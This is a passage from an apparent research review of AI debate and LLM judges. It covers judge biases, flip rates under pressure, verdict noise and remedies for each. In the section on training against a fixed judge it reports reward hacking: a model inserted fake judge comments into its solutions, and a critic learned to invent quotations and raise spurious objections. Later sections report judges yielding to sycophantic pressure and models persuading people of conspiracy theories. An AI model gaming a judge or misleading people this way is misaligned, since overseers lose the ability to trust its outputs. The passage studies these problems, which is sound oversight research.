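A speech's appearance can also help it win. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models judge pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Other pairs matched an answer with a longer version that added no facts. The table shows the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the plain or shorter one. For example, a score of 0.76 could mean the judge chose the formatted answer 88% of the time and the plain one 12%.

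| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Some preference for formatting is reasonable because it can make a text easier to read. But every model except GPT-4o preferred the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two people who looked at 30 of the pairs. Order had almost no effect on these judges, with scores no higher than 0.04.

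The preference for length varies more. Three of the judges favoured padding, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. All five still chose a complete answer over a cut-off version at least 88% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026 and found a stronger preference against padding than Claude Sonnet 4 showed. All five were noticeably less likely to choose the better answer when it was padded. A long speech could therefore help or hurt a debater, depending on the judge.

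Emotional tone affected even the newest judges. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language models had a similarly strong bias. These results probably overstate the effect of tone. Both answers reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. The emotional rewrite may have made it less clear, which would have given a judge a good reason to change its verdict.

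### Measuring how often persuasion wins

The persuasion override rate is the share of cases in which the judge picks the false side after hearing it argued persuasively. It counts every wrong verdict equally. Agarwal and Khanna added a confidence-weighted version because a confident mistake is more serious than one that was close to a guess. It is the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts divided by its total confidence in all its verdicts.

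Suppose a judge gives four verdicts. One is wrong, with a confidence of 0.9, and three are right, with confidences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The unweighted error rate is 1/4, or 25%. The error rate weighted by confidence is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) = 0.9 / 3.0, or 30%.

The weighted rate is higher here because the judge was more confident in its mistake (0.9) than on average (0.75). Halving all four confidences would still give a rate of 30%, so the rate does not show how confident the judge was in absolute terms. Checking whether the judge's confidence matches its accuracy also requires a measure such as the Brier score.

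Agarwal and Khanna calculated confidence by multiplying two numbers. The first was the judge's stated confidence, rescaled so that 4 out of 5 became 0.8. The second was the probability the model gave to its preferred answer when it had to choose between "Answer A" and "Answer B". If that probability was 0.92, the combined confidence was 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

Agarwal and Khanna tested five small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on *TruthfulQA* questions and varied the word limit from 30 to 300. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest at 90 to 120 words. Above that, it rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers contain too little detail to reveal the truth, while long ones leave more room for emotional appeals. Both sides had the same limit, so the results do not show whether a judge favours the side that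 writes more.

The rates are also hard to apply to ordinary debates because only the false side had instructions to persuade and neither side could reply to the other. A second set of debates with a persuasive true side and a neutral false side would show how many of the wrong verdicts were due to style.

### Good speeches and true conclusions

Model judges can recognise a good debate speech about as well as people can, but this is little evidence that they can recognise a true claim. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to rate 631 opening speeches on topics such as whether to ban anonymous posts. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5. The larger models generally ranked the speeches in much the same order as people, and some agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with one another.

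The model judges gave lower scores than people did, however, especially to speeches written by machines. Qwen-2.5-72B and people both gave human experts' speeches an average of about 4, but Qwen gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. An experimenter who accepts only speeches above a certain score would therefore need a different threshold for a model judge. The best model judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of human experts.

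Debaters can win more often with arguments that are rated lower in quality. Before the debates, Carro and colleagues (2025) recorded which side of each question the debaters favoured. The debaters won more often when they argued for that side. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments, it rated the ones that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. Scoring speeches for quality is therefore a poor way to check the verdict.

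### Conspiracy theories and a single persuasive model

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is easier to persuade people of true beliefs than of false ones. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Nobody argued the other side, so the design resembles consultancy more than debate.

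The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | After arguments for the theory | After arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Truth had no consistent advantage unless the model had to argue accurately. People rated arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than arguments against them, but arguments against a theory were more likely to change someone's mind completely. With the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in the intended direction after arguments against a theory, compared with 7% after arguments for it.

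The instruction to be accurate worked partly because it led GPT-4o to fail to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. But accurate statements could still mislead. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out their context, and a judge who checked such claims one at a time would find little wrong.

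GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. This is good behaviour in a chatbot but a problem for a debate experiment. If the debater on the false side gives up or argues for the truth, the judge's task becomes too easy, and debate looks more reliable than it is. Researchers therefore need to confirm that both debaters argue for their assigned sides.

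After the conversations in favour of a theory, people had another conversation that corrected the model's false claims. In the first experiment, their belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This supports the idea behind debate, that a refutation can undo the effect of a falsehood. But people received the correction after they had already changed their minds, like a judge who hears a challenge only after giving a verdict. They were also told that the first model had misled them, which a judge in a debate would not know.

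### When persuasive skill helps the truth

Khan and colleagues' judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive. A skilled debater on the true side can explain its evidence better and expose more of its opponent's mistakes. If the true side has better material to work with, it should benefit when both debaters are equally skilled.

Carro and colleagues (2025) found that models win more often when they argue for their own view, and they take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge already shared those views. It chose the same side of a question in about 85% of the debates, regardless of which models were arguing. A debater that held the view most common among models would therefore win more often when defending it, even if it argued no better.

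Only one side in the detective debates had rewritten speeches, so these debates do not contradict the case for skill. They show that a judge is vulnerable when one debater uses a technique and the other does not respond to it. A direct test of skill would give both debaters the same techniques and let each criticise the other's use of them. Skill would have helped if the judge then favoured the true side more often than in plain debates.

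### Remedies for a biased judge

The usual remedy for order effects in a debate with simultaneous speeches is to show the judge the same speeches with the order of the two sides reversed. This does not work for alternating speeches, where the second speaker replies to the first, so the experimenter has to rerun the debate with the other side starting.

The results also depend on how a study counts disagreements between the two verdicts. Soumik counted them as ties. On everyday chatbot requests, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences from 63.5% to 68.2%, while the other four judges had smaller gains that could be due to chance. But on a set of trick questions where one answer was clearly better, all five judges did worse, and GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3%.

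If a judge picks the right answer in only one of the two orders, it is right half the time when each pair is judged in a single order. If every disagreement between the orders counts as a tie, the judge is never right on such a pair. The same would happen with factual claims, because a claim cannot be tied between true and false. Averaging the judge's confidence over both orders is a better rule. Lukassen and colleagues tried this with typed decision models and found that it removed the order effect and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, using twice the computation.

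Rubrics, which list criteria for the judge to score, have weaker support. In Soumik's tests, adding only a rubric changed agreement on everyday requests by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes were significant. On the trick questions, it lowered Llama 3.3's result from 66.5% to 58.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better, raising Claude Sonnet 4's result on the trick questions from 74.0% to 87.0% and reducing its preference for formatting from 0.68 to 0.49. Removing the formatting before the judge reads the speeches is simpler than either method.

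A rubric can also add its own order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes experiments in which six model judges chose a score for a single text from a list. The position of a score in the list affected how often they chose it. The remedy is to vary the order of the scores and combine the results.

Liu and colleagues suggest that human judges rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a side, but they did not test this. In their study, people who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who gave an explanation. Most of this difference came from "The Diamond Necklace", where 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence chose the right suspect, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the story about the quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly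 worse than the rest. Relying on physical evidence also did not protect people from style, since they chose the manipulated side in 69% of the manipulated debates. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help in some cases but would not be a general defence.

### Training against a fixed judge

Training debaters against a fixed judge can lead to reward hacking, where they learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses and earn more reward while getting worse at the task itself. Debate could make this problem worse by training two models to manipulate the judge, or reduce it if each model exposes the other's tricks.

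*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that debate training can reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate condition, the model also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

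In the baseline, the judge approved more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. The model learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With debate, the judge stayed good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the model trained on the true answers.

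The two-point gain at the peak is small. Accuracy also stayed near the peak, which is more useful because someone without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

This success depended on a word limit. In early tests without one, the critic wrote longer and longer speeches and won on almost every problem because the judge preferred longer ones. A penalty for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but the solutions' accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

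Instructions to be honest were much less effective than the limit. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received more reward for objecting.

With a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable, and its accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge without a reply. A reply did not help the standard judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals added little. A reply may therefore be worth including mainly when the judge cannot check the critic's objections on its own.

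Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar but less successful experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They point out that the model could already solve most of its problems before training, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Both experiments used mathematics, which may suit debate especially well because a judge can recalculate a disputed step.

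## Whether a judge repeats its own verdict

Style and speaking order can change a verdict even when the evidence stays the same. A model judge may also give different verdicts on an identical transcript. If it reads the shark transcript ten times, it might answer seven times that sharks can get cancer and three times that they cannot.

A judge is reliable if it repeats its verdicts and valid if they are right. The judge that consistently endorses the shark myth is reliable but not valid. The judge whose verdicts vary is unreliable, though it is right more often than not. Unreliability limits validity because a claim has only one correct answer, so whenever two runs on the same claim disagree, at least one is wrong. A judge whose verdicts differ in 10% of pairs of runs must be wrong in at least 5% of runs.

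Suppose the wavering judge has a 70% chance of being right each time it reads the transcript. Two runs disagree if one is right and the other is wrong. This can happen in two orders, each with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the judge disagrees with itself in 42% of pairs of runs. A judge that is right only 30% of the time disagrees with itself just as often. Repeated runs therefore measure how much a judge wavers, but finding out whether it leans towards the right verdict requires ground truth.

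### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the rate at which a judge flips its verdict when it is given the same material again. Researchers need it to interpret every other flip rate, including the rate after a new round of argument. If a judge changes 6% of its verdicts when given the same transcript again, changing 7% after a position swap is hardly evidence of an order effect.

The simplest way to measure how much a judge's verdicts vary by chance is to give it the same transcript several times, each time in a new conversation. If the debaters argue again, the verdict may also change because they wrote something different. The judges were therefore only one possible reason the accuracy of Chowdhury and colleagues' courtroom system varied so much between runs.

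Another method is to change something that carries no information. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta added a random 64-character string to the judge's instructions and told the judge to ignore it. Unlike a paraphrase, the string can't alter the meaning of the task, even slightly.

Swapping positions adds no information if the speeches were simultaneous. Verdict flips that mostly favour one position suggest order bias as well as noise, and repeating the judgment in the same order will not remove that bias.

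Published flip rates are hard to compare because researchers count flips differently. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, counts the share of runs that differ from the judge's most common verdict, which is 30% for a judge with a 70–30 split. *Pinned and Still Unstable* uses the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is 42% for the same judge. A third option is the share of claims on which the verdict ever changes. That would be 97% with ten runs per claim, and it rises with every extra run.

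### How often judges waver

Researchers have mostly measured noise floors for judges that compare two answers or classify texts, not for judges of debates. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reports on four such judges at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most probable next word and so, in principle, repeat itself exactly. Each judge compared answers from ten models with a reference answer, making every comparison ten times with the same model version and order.

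On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 requests to chatbots, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in 0.13% of pairs of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5.16%, about forty times as often. On a second set, AlpacaEval 2, the figures were 0.24% and 9.71%. The likely cause is rounding differences that depend on which other requests the servers are processing, but the experiment did not test this.

These judges' flips are concentrated in a few items on which their verdicts change often. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of its Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed, which gives its overall flip rate of about 5% (0.125 × 0.40). Half of these inconsistent comparisons were split 7–3 or more evenly. Ten runs contain 45 pairs, so a 7–3 split produces 21 disagreements, or 47%, while a single differing run produces 9, or 20%.

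The judges differed in how often their verdicts varied when a comparison was repeated, from roughly one comparison in 260 for Haiku to one in seven for Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard. Where verdicts did vary, they varied by about the same amount for each judge. Haiku's consistency does not make it the better judge, because the experiment had no ground truth and a judge with a fixed bias would look just as consistent.

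Totals were more stable than single verdicts. With Gemini as judge, the same three models came top in all ten runs. A debate experiment's overall accuracy may therefore be repeatable even if many of the individual verdicts are not, but this is little help to someone checking a single claim.

The newest models are still not perfectly consistent, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a Google DeepMind test of 18 models, has 544 elementary prompts in families of four. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on just over 92% of the families. When a single success was enough, the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100%.

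The strict score magnifies rare mistakes. A model that is right on 99.5% of attempts would get sixteen in a row right only 92% of the time. The inconsistency was also greatest in basic visual perception, which the judge of a written debate does not need.

### What repeated voting can fix

One remedy for a judge whose verdict changes between runs is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. With three runs, a judge that is right 70% of the time produces a correct majority if all three runs are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. On a claim the judge gets right only 40% of the time, the total is 35.2% (0.064 + 0.288). Voting makes the judge's more frequent verdict even more likely, whether or not that verdict is correct.

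Suppose a test contains equal numbers of these two kinds of claim. One run per claim gives an accuracy of 55%, three give 56.8% and eleven give 58.4%. With many more votes, accuracy approaches 100% on the easier half but 0% on the harder half, so overall accuracy falls towards 50%, which is worse than a single run. Meanwhile, the verdicts become more repeatable, so an experimenter who checked only consistency would think the judge was still improving.

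To measure how many votes it takes to settle a verdict, Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of good answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task. Both models ran at the default temperature, which allows some randomness. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict.

Flip rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in every run on 8 tasks and GPT-4.1-mini on 10, but each departed from its most common verdict in more than a fifth of runs on 8 others. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict received only 44% of the votes, with the rest split between two other verdicts because the judge could also declare a tie. Both judges had flip rates below 5% on knowledge tasks, the category closest to factual claims, but there were only three such tasks. Yagubyan shuffled the two answers between runs, so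 some flips may reflect order bias rather than chance.

A single run matched the judge's 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Using three votes raised this to about 90%, and using eleven raised it to 95%. On the 15 least stable tasks, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%. The table, which assumes two possible verdicts and independent runs, shows why some verdicts need so many votes.

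| Share of runs with the judge's usual verdict | Majority of 3 runs matches it | Majority of 11 runs matches it | Runs needed for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% | 15 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | about 65 |

Giving every claim the same number of runs is therefore wasteful. Yagubyan suggests starting with 5 to 10 runs and adding more, up to 50 in total, if the verdict is close. The first stage will miss some unstable claims, since a judge that splits 70–30 on a claim gives five identical verdicts about one time in six.

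This experiment had no ground truth either, so the 95% figure measures reliability, not accuracy. Yagubyan calls the minority verdicts "incorrect outcomes", but the 50-run majority could be wrong, and an eleven-run majority would then usually repeat the mistake.

Lowering the temperature to zero takes less computation than voting. It reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But at temperature zero, a nearly undecided judge may give its slightly preferred verdict almost every time, which hides its uncertainty without making it more accurate.

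Neither remedy addresses the wording of the instructions. When Yagubyan reworded them without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, even though each majority came from 20 runs. Some of these cases may have been near ties. Still, a judge that returns the same verdict 20 times may be consistent only for that wording of the prompt.

### When someone challenges the verdict

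A judge that rarely changes its verdict when the prompt is repeated may still change it when someone disputes it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of answers at temperature zero. Repeating the prompt changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When the follow-up message favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed. Messages that cited experts who disagreed with the judge changed 74%.

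In a second test, the message favoured one of the answers regardless of the judge's choice, so it often supported the existing verdict. The flip rate was 19.4%. The judges chose the favoured answer no more often than after a neutral request, so they must have moved away from it about as often as towards it. This suggests that they changed their verdicts because they were challenged, whichever answer the message favoured, but that explanation fits poorly with the first test, in which nearly half of the verdicts moved to the favoured answer.

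*Jagged Judges* covers far more judges and tasks, with nine models and 14 tasks. The tasks mainly concerned safety and content classification rather than factual claims. For example, the models decided whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, whether a text was toxic, or whether an answer to a political question was evasive. The researchers mostly chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. Half of the tasks required one of two verdicts, and the other half required a score from 1 to 5. On the scored tasks, a flip usually meant a change of at least two points.

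The researchers then disputed each verdict for up to ten turns. In some challenges, they followed a script and asked whether the judge was sure, gave a counterargument, cited an expert with 15 years of experience, or claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. Another version mixed these tactics. In the adaptive version, a second model read the conversation and wrote each new message to try to overturn the verdict.

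Depending on the judge, flip rates averaged 2% to 9% across the three trivial changes (identical repeats, random strings and position swaps). The paper's headline figures for pressure vary across tasks rather than judges, from 25% to 71% with scripted pushback and from 62% to 91% with an adaptive persuader.

The headline scripted range matches the results for the three invented reviewers on the two-verdict tasks, but a plain counterargument flipped only 2% of verdicts on one of the scored tasks. In the headline adaptive range, a verdict counts as overturned if any of three persuader models succeeded. The rates after ten turns are lower, at 54.5% for two-verdict tasks and 44.5% for scores, apparently because they are averaged across the persuaders.

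The table shows the flip rates for each judge. The last column is the average over all six kinds of pressure.

| Judge | Identical repeats | Random string | Position swap | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.1% | 5.7% | 2.7% | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 3.3% | 58% |
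| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 9.9% | 6.4% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4% | 7.0% | 2.9% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 11.7% | 11.8% | 5.4% | 19% |

For five of the nine judges, swapping positions appears to cause fewer flips than changing nothing, probably because each judge had one chance to flip with the swap but ten with the repeats.

More surprisingly, the three judges whose verdicts varied most under trivial changes, Grok 4.1 Reasoning and the two Gemini models, changed their verdicts least often under pressure. They were also the only three that reasoned at length before answering. Their reasoning may differ from run to run, which would make their verdicts vary more, but it may also give those verdicts better support. The two versions of Grok 4.1 fit this explanation, since the reasoning version's verdicts varied more on repetition but changed under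 pressure about half as often, though one pair of models is too little to establish it.

Comparing items instead of judges gives the opposite pattern. When judges wavered on an item during identical repeats, their verdicts on it also tended to flip under pressure, with an average rank correlation of 0.42. Repeated runs can therefore help identify verdicts that are more likely to flip, but they do not show which judge will best resist a challenge.

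Five of the six datasets include correct answers. On these, 56% to 63% of flips under scripted pressure were corrupting, meaning they changed a right verdict to a wrong one. The share was 70% under adaptive pressure. The researchers conclude that the judges' tendency to please overpowers accurate reassessment. However, if a judge started out right on 60% of items and flipped at random, about 60% of its flips would also be corrupting, because it would have more right verdicts than wrong ones to flip.

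Dutta and Moharir's results show how this happens. Their judges initially agreed with human preferences on 68% of the pairs. Under pressure, they changed 45% of those verdicts and 54% of the others, so they were somewhat more willing to give up a wrong verdict than a right one. But because most of their initial verdicts were right, they gave up right verdicts on 31% of all pairs (0.68 × 0.45) and wrong ones on 17% (0.32 × 0.54). As a result, 64% of the flips were harmful, and agreement with people fell by about 13 points. The judges' confidence was always at least 70 out of 100, so it gave no warning of this.

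*Jagged Judges* used borderline items, which raised some of its flip rates. Scripted pressure flipped 18% to 29% of verdicts on those items, depending on the form of pressure, but 12% to 20% on 100 unfiltered items from one of the safety datasets. The adaptive persuaders flipped about 70% on both sets.

One task, deciding whether a person or an AI had written a text, did have a plain factual answer. Its flip rates were among the highest, at 41% to 71% under scripted pressure when the judge chose between two verdicts. The judge had only the writing style as evidence, so it could not check the challenger's assertions. A debate judge without access to the sources is in a similar position, except that the opposing debater can answer a misleading argument. Nobody defended the original verdict in these tests, so the results apply most directly to systems that let the losing side argue with the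 judge after the decision.

### The same questions for ten weeks

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is about chatbots that answer questions directly, without a debate. Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, then assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One criterion was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

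Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive topics Full Fact tested. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer. Other mistakes had little to do with inconsistency, such as when several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot could repeat such an answer every day for ten weeks, so consistency does not show that an answer is correct.

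A chatbot may be right to change its answer. Some models gave outdated information because they did not recognise that a policy or figure had changed. If a rule changes in the fifth week, a chatbot that repeats its first answer becomes wrong. To tell noise from a justified update, researchers need to record the correct answer for each day along with the chatbot's.

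## How verdicts are tracked from round to round

A judge may have new reason to change its verdict after another round of speeches, but not after rereading the same transcript. In the shark debate, the bonnethead study sounds impressive in round one, and a judge might reasonably lean towards the myth. In round two, the other side points out that the experiment used human cells in a dish, and the judge should then lean away from the myth. Recording the verdict after every round, rather than only at the end, shows when the judge changed its mind, whether the change was for the better, and whether the later rounds had any effect.

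### Asking the same question four times

For a three-round debate, the experimenter asks the judge four times for a verdict and the probability that the claim is true. The judge first sees only the claim, then the claim with the speeches from round one, then with those from rounds one and two, and finally with those from all three.

The probability tracked across rounds should be the judge's probability that the claim is true, not its confidence in its verdict. If a judge says "true" with 80% confidence and "false" with 70% confidence a round later, its confidence has dropped by only ten points, but its probability that the claim is true has fallen from 80% to 30%.

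The experimenter can open a new conversation for each of the four questions and paste in the transcript so far. The judge then cannot see its earlier answers, so asking early does not affect the final verdict. This method has two modest drawbacks. The judge reads round one three times and round two twice, which at 200 words per round means 1,200 words instead of 600. Each answer also varies a little by chance, so some changes of verdict between rounds will be random.

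The alternative is to use one continuing conversation, in which the judge can see its earlier verdicts when it reads each new round. People follow debates this way, and they cannot choose to forget earlier rounds. To get human verdicts that weren't influenced by earlier ones, an experimenter would have to show different people different numbers of rounds, and then could not tell who had changed their mind.

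A continuing conversation can anchor a model to its first answer, because each reply depends on everything in the conversation, including the model's own earlier text. A judge that has already written "true, 80%" and given reasons may interpret new arguments to fit those reasons, or adjust the 80% only slightly when the evidence calls for a large change. Its verdicts then look steadier than they would if it had judged the whole transcript afresh. The simplest check is to judge the same debates both ways. If the judge ends on its first verdict more often in the continuing conversation, and the difference is larger than chance variation, anchoring is the likely cause.

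*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* is an early example of the continuing form, with human judges. They stated a probability for each of two answers before the debate and after every round, then chose whether to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of their final probability for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they had asked for another round. A judge who continued twice and ended at 80% on the correct answer scored −0.32 − 0.10, or −0.42. The logarithm rewards judges for reporting honest probabilities, and the penalty encourages them to stop once they are unlikely to learn much from another round.

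The debaters in that experiment could see the judge's probabilities after each round, so they could aim their next speech at the judge's doubts. This may improve the debate, but measuring the probabilities then changes the transcript. To measure the effect of each round, an experiment should hide the probabilities from the debaters.

### Flips, reversals and settled verdicts

The table shows an imaginary record of ten claims with known answers, judged in fresh contexts.

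| Claim | Before the debate | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | right | right | right | right | 0 each |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | right | 2 |
| 6 and 7 | wrong | right | right | right | 1 each |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | right | right | 1 |
| 9 | wrong | right | wrong | right | 3 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

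The flip rate of a round is the share of claims whose verdict changed from the previous round. When ground truth is available, each flip can be classified as corrective or corrupting.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Corrective flips | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Corrupting flips | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy after the round | 70% | 70% | 80% |

Round two changed four verdicts, two in each direction, so accuracy stayed the same.

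Four of the ten first verdicts survive, meaning that the judge never changes them (claims 1, 2, 3 and 10). Comparing only the first and last columns would give five, because the judge dropped its first verdict on claim 5 and later returned to it. A return to a dropped verdict is a reversal. Since there are only two possible verdicts, every flip after a claim's first flip is a reversal, so claim 5 has one and claim 9 has two.

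The settling round is the round after which the verdict no longer changes. It is round one for claims 6 and 7, and round two for claims 4, 5 and 8. Claims 1, 2, 3 and 10 were settled before the debate began. For claim 9 it is round three, but that was the last round, and a fourth might have changed the verdict again. A verdict that changes in the last round is best recorded as unsettled.

Suppose this judge has a noise floor of 10%. Noise alone could then account for the single flip in round three. But it would produce four flips in ten claims only about once in 80 rounds, so the first two rounds probably did change the judge's mind. A real experiment needs far more than ten claims and should measure the noise floor separately at each stage, because a judge may waver more before the debate, when it has little information, than after three rounds.

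The judge can also keep its verdict while becoming much more or less sure of it. Rahman and colleagues therefore recorded how confidence changed for each combination of right and wrong answers before and after a session. Confidence tended to rise after consultancies whether or not the judge was right, but it followed correctness more closely after debates.

### Models that stick to their first verdict

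Measuring flip rates doesn't require ground truth. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and ask whether they were at fault. They chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. Two models each picked one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was to blame or that nobody was. If the models disagreed, they read each other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. The models debated to reach agreement, without a judge.

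Their change-of-verdict rate is the share of dilemmas in which a model changed its round-one verdict.

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Change-of-verdict rates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The rates understate how readily some of the models changed their verdicts, because they include dilemmas on which both models agreed in the first round and had no reason to change. GPT-4.1 and Gemini went on to a second round in 46.4% of cases. In those cases, Gemini changed its verdict about 89% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 1%. Counting only the cases that reach a second round matters for any debate that can end early.

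GPT-4.1 behaved quite differently when the models answered in turn and the second could read the first's verdict before giving its own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates inertia from conformity. Inertia is how much more likely a model is to choose a verdict because it chose that verdict in the previous round, and conformity is how much more likely it is to choose a verdict because other models have chosen it. In these debates, GPT-4.1 was among the more conforming models. It seems to have followed other models readily before it had stated a verdict, but to have kept its verdict once it had stated one.

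Anchoring would produce this pattern, so asking a judge in a continuing conversation for a verdict before the debate may make the debate less effective. The effect may differ in size for a judge of factual claims, since these models were discussing moral questions with equals. The change-of-verdict rate can be used for factual claims without modification. When a claim has a known answer, the experimenter can also divide the changes into corrective and corrupting ones.

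### When a change of mind is rational

A judge that ignored every debate would never flip, so a low flip rate does not by itself show that a judge is reliable. A judge that flipped twice on the same claim might have had good reason each time. A useful test has to compare how much the judge's beliefs changed with how much it learned.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test of this kind that does not require the right answers. Let p be the judge's probability that the claim is true. The judge's uncertainty is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and is zero when the judge is certain either way. The movement in a round is the square of the change in p. If a judge revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, total movement should equal the total fall in uncertainty, on average over many claims.

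The reason is that a rational judge cannot predict the direction of its own next change. If it expected the next round to raise its probability from 0.6 to 0.7 on average, it should already be at 0.7. Write p for the probability before a round and q for the probability after it. The result then follows in three steps:

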